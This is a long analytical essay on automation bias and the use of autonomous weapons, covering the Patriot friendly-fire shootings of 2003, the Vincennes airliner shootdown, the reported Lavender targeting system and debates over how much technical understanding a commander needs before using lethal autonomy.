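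The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just the Iraqi threat, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about which aircraft were nearby.

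If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile. Given their training, the crew's decision to fire was understandable, and studying the same screen more carefully might not have changed it.

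After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed.

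In early April, a battery reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor neared the expected target, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18, and destroyed the aircraft.

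Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The director needed to predict what his order would do with the system in that mode, and knowing how often Patriot hit ballistic missiles would not have helped. The safeguard had made the prediction harder by turning a routine preparation step into the last human decision before launch.

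### A good record against missiles

Patriot performed well against its intended targets in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. This was much better evidence than the Army had for its claims about Scuds in 1991, and it gave commanders good reason to rely on Patriot against missiles.

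The two shootings can look frequent or extremely rare, depending on the denominator. Two of the American units' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. A commander who heard only the second figure might have thought the risk negligible, although the two shootings killed three people within a month.

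The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war in which friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had still shot down two friendly aircraft, fewer than 1% of engagements would have been mistaken, even though the system would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles.

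Testing could not have shown that such shootings were rare enough. Keeping the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft over 41,000 sorties to one in ten would require a rate of about one shooting per 410,000 sorties. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million independent friendly sorties without a wrongful engagement. Tests could still reveal that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, and commanders could then reduce the danger in other ways, such as the safe return corridors that the board recommended.

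### What earlier tests had shown

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where there are many more aircraft and objects are harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on had found the engagement logic too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft.

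In 1991, the Army had a strong reason to use Patriot's automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success that year made the Army complacent. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

Testers had already found much of what later went wrong with the Patriot missile system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. Philip Coyle,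 a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communication problems in identifying friends and foes as far back as the early 1990s (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

According to Ding, pilots feared flying where Patriots operated because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. The pilots' fears appear to have been more justified than the crews' confidence, but they did not lead to a lasting fix.

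The F/A-18 shooting, which resulted from a false missile track, was much harder for testers to predict than the Tornado shooting. Ding attributes such tracks to several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. A test with one battery could not have reproduced that, and even a test with several might have missed it if they were spaced differently.

### Why the knowledge did not change practice

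Some people who could have acted on the misclassification problem knew about it. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that the Army did not include it in operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Developers looked for better technical ways to classify targets, and the units and trainers accepted the developers' lack of urgency after Patriot's apparent success in 1991. Crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

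The Army's training made this belief harder to correct. Training concentrated on getting routine drills right, and evaluators scored crews on the same drills, so a crew could earn good marks without questioning the computer. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the chain of command. Its own board of inquiry later concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

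Hawley had tried to warn the Army. In 1992 he wrote a paper on automation in air defence and urged system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, but he says his warnings had no effect. After the shootings, he gave the paper to the leader of the inquiry, and a technical specialist on the team told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon bought software. In a waterfall process, officials settle the requirements first, contractors build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Ding cites an earlier General Accounting Office finding that the Army had gone ahead with Patriot production despite major problems in tests. He also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better in 2003, since they would have had just as little time and the same poor information.

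The two explanations are largely compatible. Better software development might have prevented the misclassification, but a crew that knew this could happen could have looked for other signs that a track was friendly. The British inquiry suggests that a short delay might have saved the Tornado. But the crew would have needed a rule that made waiting acceptable, because its members could reasonably fear punishment or death if they waited and the missile was real.

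### Changes after the shootings

The most drastic change came immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use in the war, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This largely removed the danger to aircraft, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no visible harm. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in place.

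In Britain, the officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that engineers change the Tornado so that any transponder failure triggered a cockpit warning. Both changes would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that fail to answer a query, regardless of how a Patriot crew interprets a missing reply.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control and training them on confusing situations that included surprises. The Army adopted some of this advice. It added further checks on decisions to fire, used incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the computer's identification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong.

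He was less impressed by the rest. As of 2017, the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those in 2003, especially when events did not go as planned. A commander who knew only that the Army had updated the software and training after the accidents would probably have trusted both too much.

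### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input, but the Navy has organised its use differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how an armed service can encourage or discourage automation bias.

| | Patriot before the 2003 shootings | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic firing | A mode with few points where operators could influence the computer's logic | A set of rules with parameters that the ship sets |
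| Identifying aircraft | Crews learned to trust the computer | Several qualified sailors check tracks, even in autonomous operation |
| Training | Routine drills | Manuals stress that equipment can fail and that sailors are responsible |

An Aegis crew can switch on separate automated rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. One sends identification queries to aircraft in a chosen area, and another assigns each track an identity from its position, speed, course and reply. A third alerts the crew to threats so that they can engage them. The most automated rule fires at anything that meets its parameters unless someone stops it. A captain can therefore automate the response to fast missiles without handing over every decision about aircraft. She still has to choose the parameters well, because overly broad ones could include a friendly aircraft, as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles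 did.

More cautious training would not necessarily have saved the Tornado. A Navy manual from 1991 warns that identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to have as many air units as possible look at an aircraft that does not reply. But if time is short and there is still no correct reply, crews must assume that the contact is an enemy, so a Navy crew with one minute to decide might also have fired.

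On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing.

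Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting down of the airliner as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. This is a stronger claim than Ding makes in his account of the official investigation, which is that the system supplied accurate data such as altitude. Ding argues that the displays made the data easy to misread. No indicator showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive readings mentally, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The crew may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for decreasing altitude.

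A third possibility is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would then have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. On any of these accounts, the crew did not knowingly reject information from Aegis, so misunderstanding seems a better description than distrust.

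Tests had given the Navy weak evidence about how crews would cope in such a situation. The General Accounting Office found that in trials at sea, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell a test was about to start when other aircraft left the area. Crews could also work out the likely direction, timing and type of attack. High scores in these trials could show that Aegis tracked and hit targets, but not that a crew would recognise an unexpected airliner during a gun battle.

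The Army and the Navy gave people very different roles in using similar technology, so knowing what the technology can do is not enough to predict how a unit will use it. These cases do not establish which service's approach is safer. Patriot's errors killed three people and the Vincennes killed 290, but all 290 were aboard one airliner. The systems also operated in different surroundings, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had far fewer people and poorer communications than a cruiser.

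Commanders can also cause accidents by avoiding automation they do not understand. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding reports that the destroyer's captain had got used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering, which caused confusion. Although the navigation system was not a weapon, an air defence crew that switched to manual control for the same reason could also lose safeguards it did not know about.

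### Lavender and its 90%

In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to help choose people to kill in Gaza. His investigation, *‘Lavender’*, for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender recommended targets but did not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The case is still relevant because Abraham describes how a single accuracy figure led an army to rely on a machine on a large scale.

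The officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand. They found it 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas, and the army then approved it for wide use. At its peak, the system had reportedly marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

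The 90% figure was apparently the share of people Lavender picked who had the link it assigned them. This is more useful than a score from an artificial test set because it takes account of how common militants were in the population. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But the estimate could be accurate only if the reviewers' judgments were, and they may have used some of the same intelligence as the machine. If a phone had passed from a militant to his cousin and neither Lavender's data nor the reviewers' showed this, the reviewers would have counted the cousin as a correct identification.

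If the 10% error rate held across all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no such link. This is an estimate of how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list. It also leaves out relatives and neighbours. The officers told Abraham that the army often bombed suspected militants at home and, early in the war, accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. Lavender's accuracy rate did not measure how many other people would be in the house.

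The error rate may also have changed after the check. One officer said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a looser one adds 17,000 names that are only 70% correct. The whole list is about 81% correct, with some 7,100 people wrongly marked. A commander who still quoted 90% would be using a figure that is correct only for the first 20,000 names.

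The officers said human approval offered little protection. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. They could catch a woman marked by mistake this way, but not a civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a fighter's, or a man with the same name as a militant. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people may miss errors even when they have time to look for them. These officers reportedly had no time to examine the underlying intelligence and were not told to do so.

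The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition of a target and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous and the sample check is not public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, which makes them hard to dismiss, but the reported 90% figure is not an established measure of Lavender's accuracy.

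### How far to trust case histories

The 2003 shootings make it hard to judge how much Patriot crews trusted the computer, because the public reports do not give the number of false tracks that crews rejected. Accidents lead to inquiries, but a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm may leave no public record. If crews acted on two false tracks and rejected twenty others, they were fairly sceptical, but if they saw only those two, they accepted every error. Hawley mentions near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but only as anecdotes.

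Ding includes one success for comparison, the software that helped the US Air Force schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. With users' help, its developers fixed an outage within 12 hours while the airlift continued. He recognises that one mission cannot establish long-term safety. Planning software also does not have to distinguish friends from enemies, so its success is weak evidence about the reliability of autonomous weapons.

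Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from the accidents. The Defense Science Board published only a few pages of findings on Patriot, and its full report and the Army's inquiry reports are classified. Hawley is one of the best-placed public witnesses, with decades of experience and access to people who took part. But he had argued against automatic mode before the war, so his account is partly a defence of his own advice. The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry support much of what he says about training and trust, but he is the main public source on how the order to ready the launchers led to the F/A-18 shooting.

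Investigators' positions can affect which causes they find. Ding notes that military officers usually run accident inquiries and often avoid implicating senior officials who bought the system. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. It covers decisions on the ship in detail but contains almost nothing about why the ship's displays lacked a climb indicator.

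Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose 80 of 100 weapon programmes receive a serious warning about automation, and five of those 80 later have a fatal accident. The inquiry into each accident will find a warning that someone ignored, although only about 6% of the warned programmes had an accident. Hawley accepts a version of this point. He thinks specialists can predict very well what kinds of errors people will make with automated systems, but not how many or when. An official who read his 1992 paper could have learned that Patriot crews were likely to trust the computer too much, but not that a Tornado with a broken transponder would fly towards one of them.

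Hindsight probably influenced the Army's board when it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board decided that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, but its members already knew the missile track was false. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

Warnings written before an accident are better evidence of what people could have known than warnings written afterward. The General Accounting Office published its criticism of the Aegis tests three weeks after the Vincennes shooting, but finished its interviews in March 1988, more than three months before the shooting. The investigators therefore could not have chosen their questions to fit the disaster. They also examined five other weapon systems at the same time.

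## How much technical understanding a decision to use force requires

In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the tactical director needed to remember that the launchers were in automatic mode. The crew that fired at the Tornado needed to know that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody needed to know how the computer worked internally.

People disagree about how much a commander must know about an autonomous weapon before she uses it. Some think a good test record is enough. Others want her to understand the weapon's limits, or to work with people who know it from long experience. A few think no amount of knowledge would make it right to kill with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

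### Relying on the test record

Commanders already use missiles whose electronics they do not understand. An officer who fires an anti-tank missile relies on engineers' repeated testing, and few people think this is irresponsible. Similarly, doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still do not fully understand how they work.

A test record may even be a better guide than a partial understanding of the mechanism. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI deferred to the machine more often than people with none. International humanitarian law has never required complete accuracy, as Kwik and Van Engers point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). They also cite the view that a weapon should be judged by its overall performance, so that an isolated malfunction does not make it unlawful.

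Engineers find it harder to estimate in advance how badly a learned system could fail than to do so for a conventional weapon. When a conventional missile's guidance is slightly off, the missile lands near its aim point, and engineers can estimate how near. Such an estimate is useful even when it shows that a weapon is inaccurate. Kwik and Van Engers mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Anyone who knew how widely the rockets scattered could have seen beforehand that they were unsuitable for use against a city.

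A munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier flies accurately to the bus, which may be anywhere in the search area. A small change, such as mud on a vehicle's doors, might raise the munition's error rate from 1% to 20%, and the commander could not predict this from the test record. If the test record applies only to the conditions of the test, she has to know which differences from those conditions matter.

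### Knowing where the weapon fails

Kwik and Van Engers, of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, think a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. They expect her to consider how small changes in the surroundings affect its performance, how many other people and machines are present, whether these are hostile, friendly or neither, and how well the weapon copes with the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. They think it would be unrealistic to expect her to trace the weapon's algorithm when lives are at stake.

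Their reason is legal, since the rules on attack depend on what a commander can foresee. They conclude that a state may be unable to use a fully opaque weapon and still comply with IHL. But opacity comes in degrees. Users can learn nothing about how some networks weigh their inputs, but can roughly rank the inputs of others by importance. If a ranking showed that a recogniser relied much more on a vehicle's outline than on its colour, a commander could infer that netting that hid the outline would be a bigger problem than mud that hid the colour.

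In this account, most of the work of assessing the weapon falls to people who handle it before the commander does. Developers look for weaknesses while they can still fix them, and reviewers can approve the weapon on conditions. A condition such as "not within two kilometres of a town in heavy rain" lets a commander act on what the engineers know without having to know it herself.

The weapons that most need to be interpretable are also the hardest to make interpretable. Armed forces want AI for cluttered, changing places where engineers cannot write the rules by hand, so developers use opaque neural networks. Making a network easier to interpret can also make it perform worse, and Kwik and Van Engers admit that the better-performing system might save more lives. They still think a state may not give up all interpretability for better performance.

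A list of known weaknesses also omits any that nobody has found. Boulanin and colleagues agree that users can operate a weapon without understanding its inner workings in depth, as long as they can predict its behaviour and effects. But when a complex system fails, people without that deeper understanding may be unable to work out what it is doing, a problem engineers call automation surprise.

Heather Roff and David Danks, in *Trust but Verify* (2018), doubt that trust can rest this heavily on predictability. They distinguish trust based on a record of predictable behaviour, which suits ordinary equipment, from the trust between soldiers who understand each other's values and dispositions. In their view, a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in a changing battle for soldiers to trust it as they trust ordinary equipment. Yet the way armed forces buy weapons and train with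 them gives soldiers no chance to develop the second kind of trust. A present-day vehicle recogniser has something like dispositions, though it has no values. A soldier can learn, for instance, whether it tends to attack or hold back when the image is poor.

### Experience with a particular weapon

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability depends on the task and the person using it. A rifle that works perfectly in a laboratory may jam in a desert, but a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will have less trouble than a novice. An autonomous weapon depends even more on the people who maintain it, arm it and deal with faults in its software. By this reasoning, a test-range score reflects both the weapon and the crew that operated it during the test.

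Wood also distinguishes unreliability from predictable misbehaviour. Many radar-hunting missiles home on the strongest radio source within view and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires such a missile where both are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has worked as designed, and the person who used it there made the mistake.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) doubts that explanations of a weapon's inner workings help much in combat. Once a munition is flying unsupervised, nobody is reading its explanations. An explanation written before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the munition might encounter a vehicle, so it would either be too long to use or leave out something important.

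People who supervise a weapon in action have little time to read explanations, and the explanations may mislead them. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a network examined a picture of a dog. The map of the points in the image that suggested a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map of the points that suggested a transverse flute. Wood also fears that officers will treat explainability as a formality and hand the weapon to someone who barely knows it. But he thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design and repair these systems.

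Wood compares the user of an autonomous weapon to a dog handler. He says that he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and can tell whether it knows there is food nearby or only hopes so. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen the dog sniff normally. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general far better than the handler and still be worse at predicting this particular dog.

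The comparison with a dog handler suits a ship's air defence system, which the same crew may operate for years. It suits a loitering munition less well, because the munition destroys itself in its first attack. Operators can learn from other copies of the munition, since they all run the same software, but those lessons apply only until the next update. A handler also sees at once when the dog makes a mistake. An operator who launches munitions for a year but rarely learns what they hit could become more confident without getting better at predicting what they will do.

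Making reliability depend on the user also lets a manufacturer blame almost any failure on the user. Testers can guard against this by stating, before the trials begin, what the task is and how much training the user will have.

### Answering for what nobody could predict

We normally hold people responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen. If a weapon that a commander aimed at tanks attacks an ambulance for reasons nobody could have anticipated, she and the developers can all say that they neither intended nor expected it. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for such an attack, and that it is wrong to fight with weapons when nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

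To close this gap, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that the people who design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for its effects, even those they cannot predict. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) describes this proposal, which Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit". For the gambit to be fair, these people must understand the weapon as well as they can and use it only when it is necessary and the benefits justify the risks. Their institutions must also audit decisions and provide redress for mistakes.

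Taddeo and Blanchard describe a "moral gambit" in which people accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions even though they can't fully predict them. They allow this only for non-lethal weapons. More technical knowledge would reduce the uncertainty, but would not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives. This position has some merit, because a commander's sincere promise to answer for whatever happens does not help her predict what the weapon will do or protect the people it might wrongly hit, such as those in an ambulance.

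Wood replies that human soldiers are unpredictable too. A commander who sends a soldier to search a tunnel cannot know exactly what he will do, because nobody knows what he will find. It is more useful to ask how he would respond to the various things he might find, and one can ask the same about a machine. Wood also notes that Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomous weapons stringently, which affects how widely their argument applies. It seems much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning during a mission than against a munition whose software stays fixed. But soldiers and machines differ in responsibility, because a court can ask a soldier why he fired and can punish him.

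In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They defend the use of lethal autonomous weapons within just war theory, without relying on the claim that the weapons would do more good than harm overall. If they are right, the lack of an obvious person to blame does not settle whether using such a weapon is permissible. That could depend instead, for example, on whether the weapon protects soldiers by shifting an unfair share of the risk to civilians.

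Chomanski accepts much of the proposal for the sake of argument but doubts that armed forces would hold anyone to account. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski also quotes Amnesty International's criticism that American commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even though their own conduct may be in question.

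His criticism weakens the gambit, because accepting responsibility means little if it has no consequences. The criticism also weakens the contrast with ordinary weapons, because people chose the target in Kabul and no one was held accountable.

### A request near a town

Suppose that intelligence officers expect ten enemy armoured vehicles to cross a river near a town on a wet November day. A commander's staff ask her to release twelve munitions that recognise and attack armoured vehicles. The munitions would search both banks for an hour. Their test file records no wrong attacks in 299 independent trials with civilian vehicles, all held on dry, open ground in summer. Today the vehicles are muddy, and about 200 civilian vehicles an hour use the road at the edge of the town. Jamming will probably cut the link to the munitions.

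The test record shows at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, but only in summer. Someone who thinks tested reliability is enough should refuse the request or ask for more trials, because reliability in mud has not been measured.

Under Kwik and Van Engers's approach, she would ask the testers what the recogniser depends on. If they can show that it relies mainly on the heat pattern of tracks and engines, she has some reason to expect that it will still work. If they don't know, she has little basis for judging the likely harm near the road.

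On Wood's view, she should look for an operator who has used this version in similar weather. If there is none, her unit could quickly gain some experience by flying a drone with the same camera and software, but no warhead, over the road. If the software correctly ignored 200 civilian vehicles, and they were varied enough to count as separate trials, she could be 95% confident that its error rate there was below about 1.5%. That hour of flying would probably tell her more about this town than the summer trials did. But at an error rate of 1.5%, the weapon would still wrongly attack three of every 200 civilian vehicles.

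Under Taddeo and Blanchard's restriction, she would have to refuse, because the munitions are lethal. Refusing seems right for the town road, where a mistake would probably kill someone and she cannot say how likely it is. It is harder to accept for an empty valley, where she could predict the consequences quite well without knowing how the recogniser would behave, because the munitions could find almost nothing except the enemy column.

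### Limits in place of knowledge

Boulanin and colleagues say that a user must have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the particular surroundings, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. Limits on area, duration, target type and the number of attacks can help her reach that certainty even when she knows little about the recogniser. A simple formula shows why:

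average number of civilian vehicles wrongly attacked ≤ the smaller of K and v × t × p

A commander sends K munitions, each of which can attack once, to search an area for t hours. Each hour, v civilian vehicles pass through the area, and the munitions would wrongly attack a share p of them. The commander does not know p, but she can choose K and t, and she can change v by choosing a different area.

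Suppose a farm track on the far bank carries about two civilian vehicles an hour. The table gives the highest average number of wrong attacks for three possible releases.

| Release | Civilian vehicles expected | If p is 1% | If p is 20% | If p is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 munitions, town road included, one hour | 200 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 munitions, farm track only, one hour | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 |
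| 2 munitions, farm track only, 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Moving the search away from the road makes the biggest difference. With the smallest release, even a recogniser that attacked every vehicle it saw would hit, on average, one civilian vehicle in every two releases. That is still a serious risk, but the commander can calculate it without knowing anything about neural networks. The smallest release can destroy at most two of the ten armoured vehicles, so it may not stop the column.

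In a more favourable case that Wood describes, an autonomous weapon clears an enemy trench within a small area and a short period. He compares this to shelling the trench with artillery, where nobody makes a new judgement between shells. The comparison is persuasive with regard to civilians, although a soldier in the trench may try to surrender under either kind of attack.

To set each limit, the commander needs other knowledge. For a limit on area, she has to know who uses the farm track today, because an evacuation could raise traffic from two vehicles an hour to hundreds. She also needs evidence that the munitions stay inside their boundary when the enemy jams their navigation. Testers can usually measure this more easily than target recognition, because they can draw the boundary on a map and see whether a munition crosses it.

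A time limit is useful to a leader only if she knows how quickly the situation can change. Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers everything in the area that fits its target profile. So her forecast has to cover the whole search, not just the moment of launch.

A limit on target type offers the least protection in this case, because an instruction to attack only armoured vehicles works only if the recogniser can identify them, which she doubts. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target profiles that could also fit civilian vehicles, unless someone can reliably keep all such vehicles out of the area.

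The limit on the number of vehicles hit holds however badly the recogniser performs. But the person deciding whether to use force still needs to know what one warhead does, because the formula counts a bus with forty passengers as one vehicle and leaves out people standing nearby.

Supervision could make up for some of what she does not know, but it takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for staffing robots safely, with one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and a safety officer. Twelve munitions with one warhead each would need 25 people, and two would need five. They also think that where civilians are concentrated and circumstances change quickly, a user cannot rely on her planning assumptions alone and needs to supervise the weapon throughout. The link is likely to fail and leave her unable to do that, which is a strong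 reason not to release the munitions near the town road.

### Comparing the weapon with people

The commander's staff may reply that people make mistakes too. Kwik and Van Engers describe the argument that machines could break the law less often because many human violations come from emotion, irrationality or bias. If a helicopter crew would hit more civilians than the munitions would, refusing to use the munitions could lead to more deaths.

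Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues for comparing the reliability of people using autonomous weapons with that of people using traditional ones, rather than comparing machines directly with humans. For this commander, the comparison depends on what else she could use. A helicopter crew might look closely at each vehicle but risk being shot down. Artillery would not distinguish between vehicles, so even a mediocre recogniser might be better than shelling the crossing.

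A fair comparison would need data on both options in similar weather, with the same mix of vehicles and the same enemy countermeasures. Researchers would have to count the civilian vehicles that each option attacked and those it correctly left alone. They would also need to record missed enemy vehicles, the number of people harmed, and the danger to the crew.

Detecting a small difference in error rates takes many observations. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to observe about 2,300 civilian vehicles for each option. For rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 for each. An exercise could include that many vehicles, but its crews would not be afraid of dying, and fear may be one of the main causes of human error.

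Combat records show how people perform when they are afraid, but they are often unreliable about how many errors people make. Khan and Gopal's estimate of the share of air strikes in Iraq that killed civilians was about thirty times the coalition's, although both figures include strikes that killed civilians for reasons other than mistaken identification. When estimates of human performance differ this much, a claim that a weapon is twice as accurate as people means little.

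Error rates also leave out how often people use a weapon. If an autonomous munition makes half as many errors per vehicle as a crew but examines four times as many vehicles, it makes twice as many errors in total. Armed forces may also use it to attack in places where they would not have risked a crew.

A comparison of error rates can count mercy as a failure. If a helicopter crew spares a lawful target, such as a truck full of exhausted soldiers driving away from the front, a scoring system may record a missed target. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a person can choose not to fire when the law would allow an attack, and that an unsupervised autonomous weapon takes this choice away from its user.

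### Who answers for a flawed approval

Suppose the commander reads in the approval that the recogniser passed its trials in rain, then releases two munitions over the farm track. One hits a muddy farm lorry and kills the driver. An inquiry later finds that all the vehicles in the rain trials were clean. A tester had noted this, but an official left the note out of the summary. The commander had asked about rain, checked the traffic and restricted the search.

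The commander would probably not be guilty of a war crime. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the International Criminal Court sets a high threshold for intent, requiring that a defendant knew the result would occur in the ordinary course of events. Some courts require only that a person knew of a risk and accepted it, but even that would be hard to prove against a commander who had good reason to believe the weapon coped with rain. To decide whether she legally caused the death, courts in most legal systems would also ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen it.

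Command responsibility, in its strict legal sense, makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It does not fill the gap, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The doctrine could still apply if, for example, an operator deliberately sent the munitions over the town and the commander ignored it.

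Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant. An official who fears the consequences of bad test results might prefer not to order the test. They discuss the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader who used an algorithm to place false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. Written requests could similarly matter in a weapons case. An email telling someone to drop the note about clean vehicles would be better evidence of intent than the recogniser's software.

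Without such an email, several people may each bear only a small share of the blame. The official who shortened the summary may have thought the note unimportant, and the senior official who signed the approval may have trusted the summary. Both had better access to the evidence than the commander did, so they deserve more of the blame, though perhaps neither committed a crime.

Kwik and Van Engers explain that even when no individual is guilty, the state must take measures to stop violations and prevent their repetition. These can include investigating, disciplining people, changing instructions, and fixing or withdrawing the weapon. If other weapons use the same algorithm, the correction must cover them too. The state may itself be responsible under international law if, for instance, its legal review was inadequate. It can also compensate the driver's family without waiting for a court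 to find anyone at fault.

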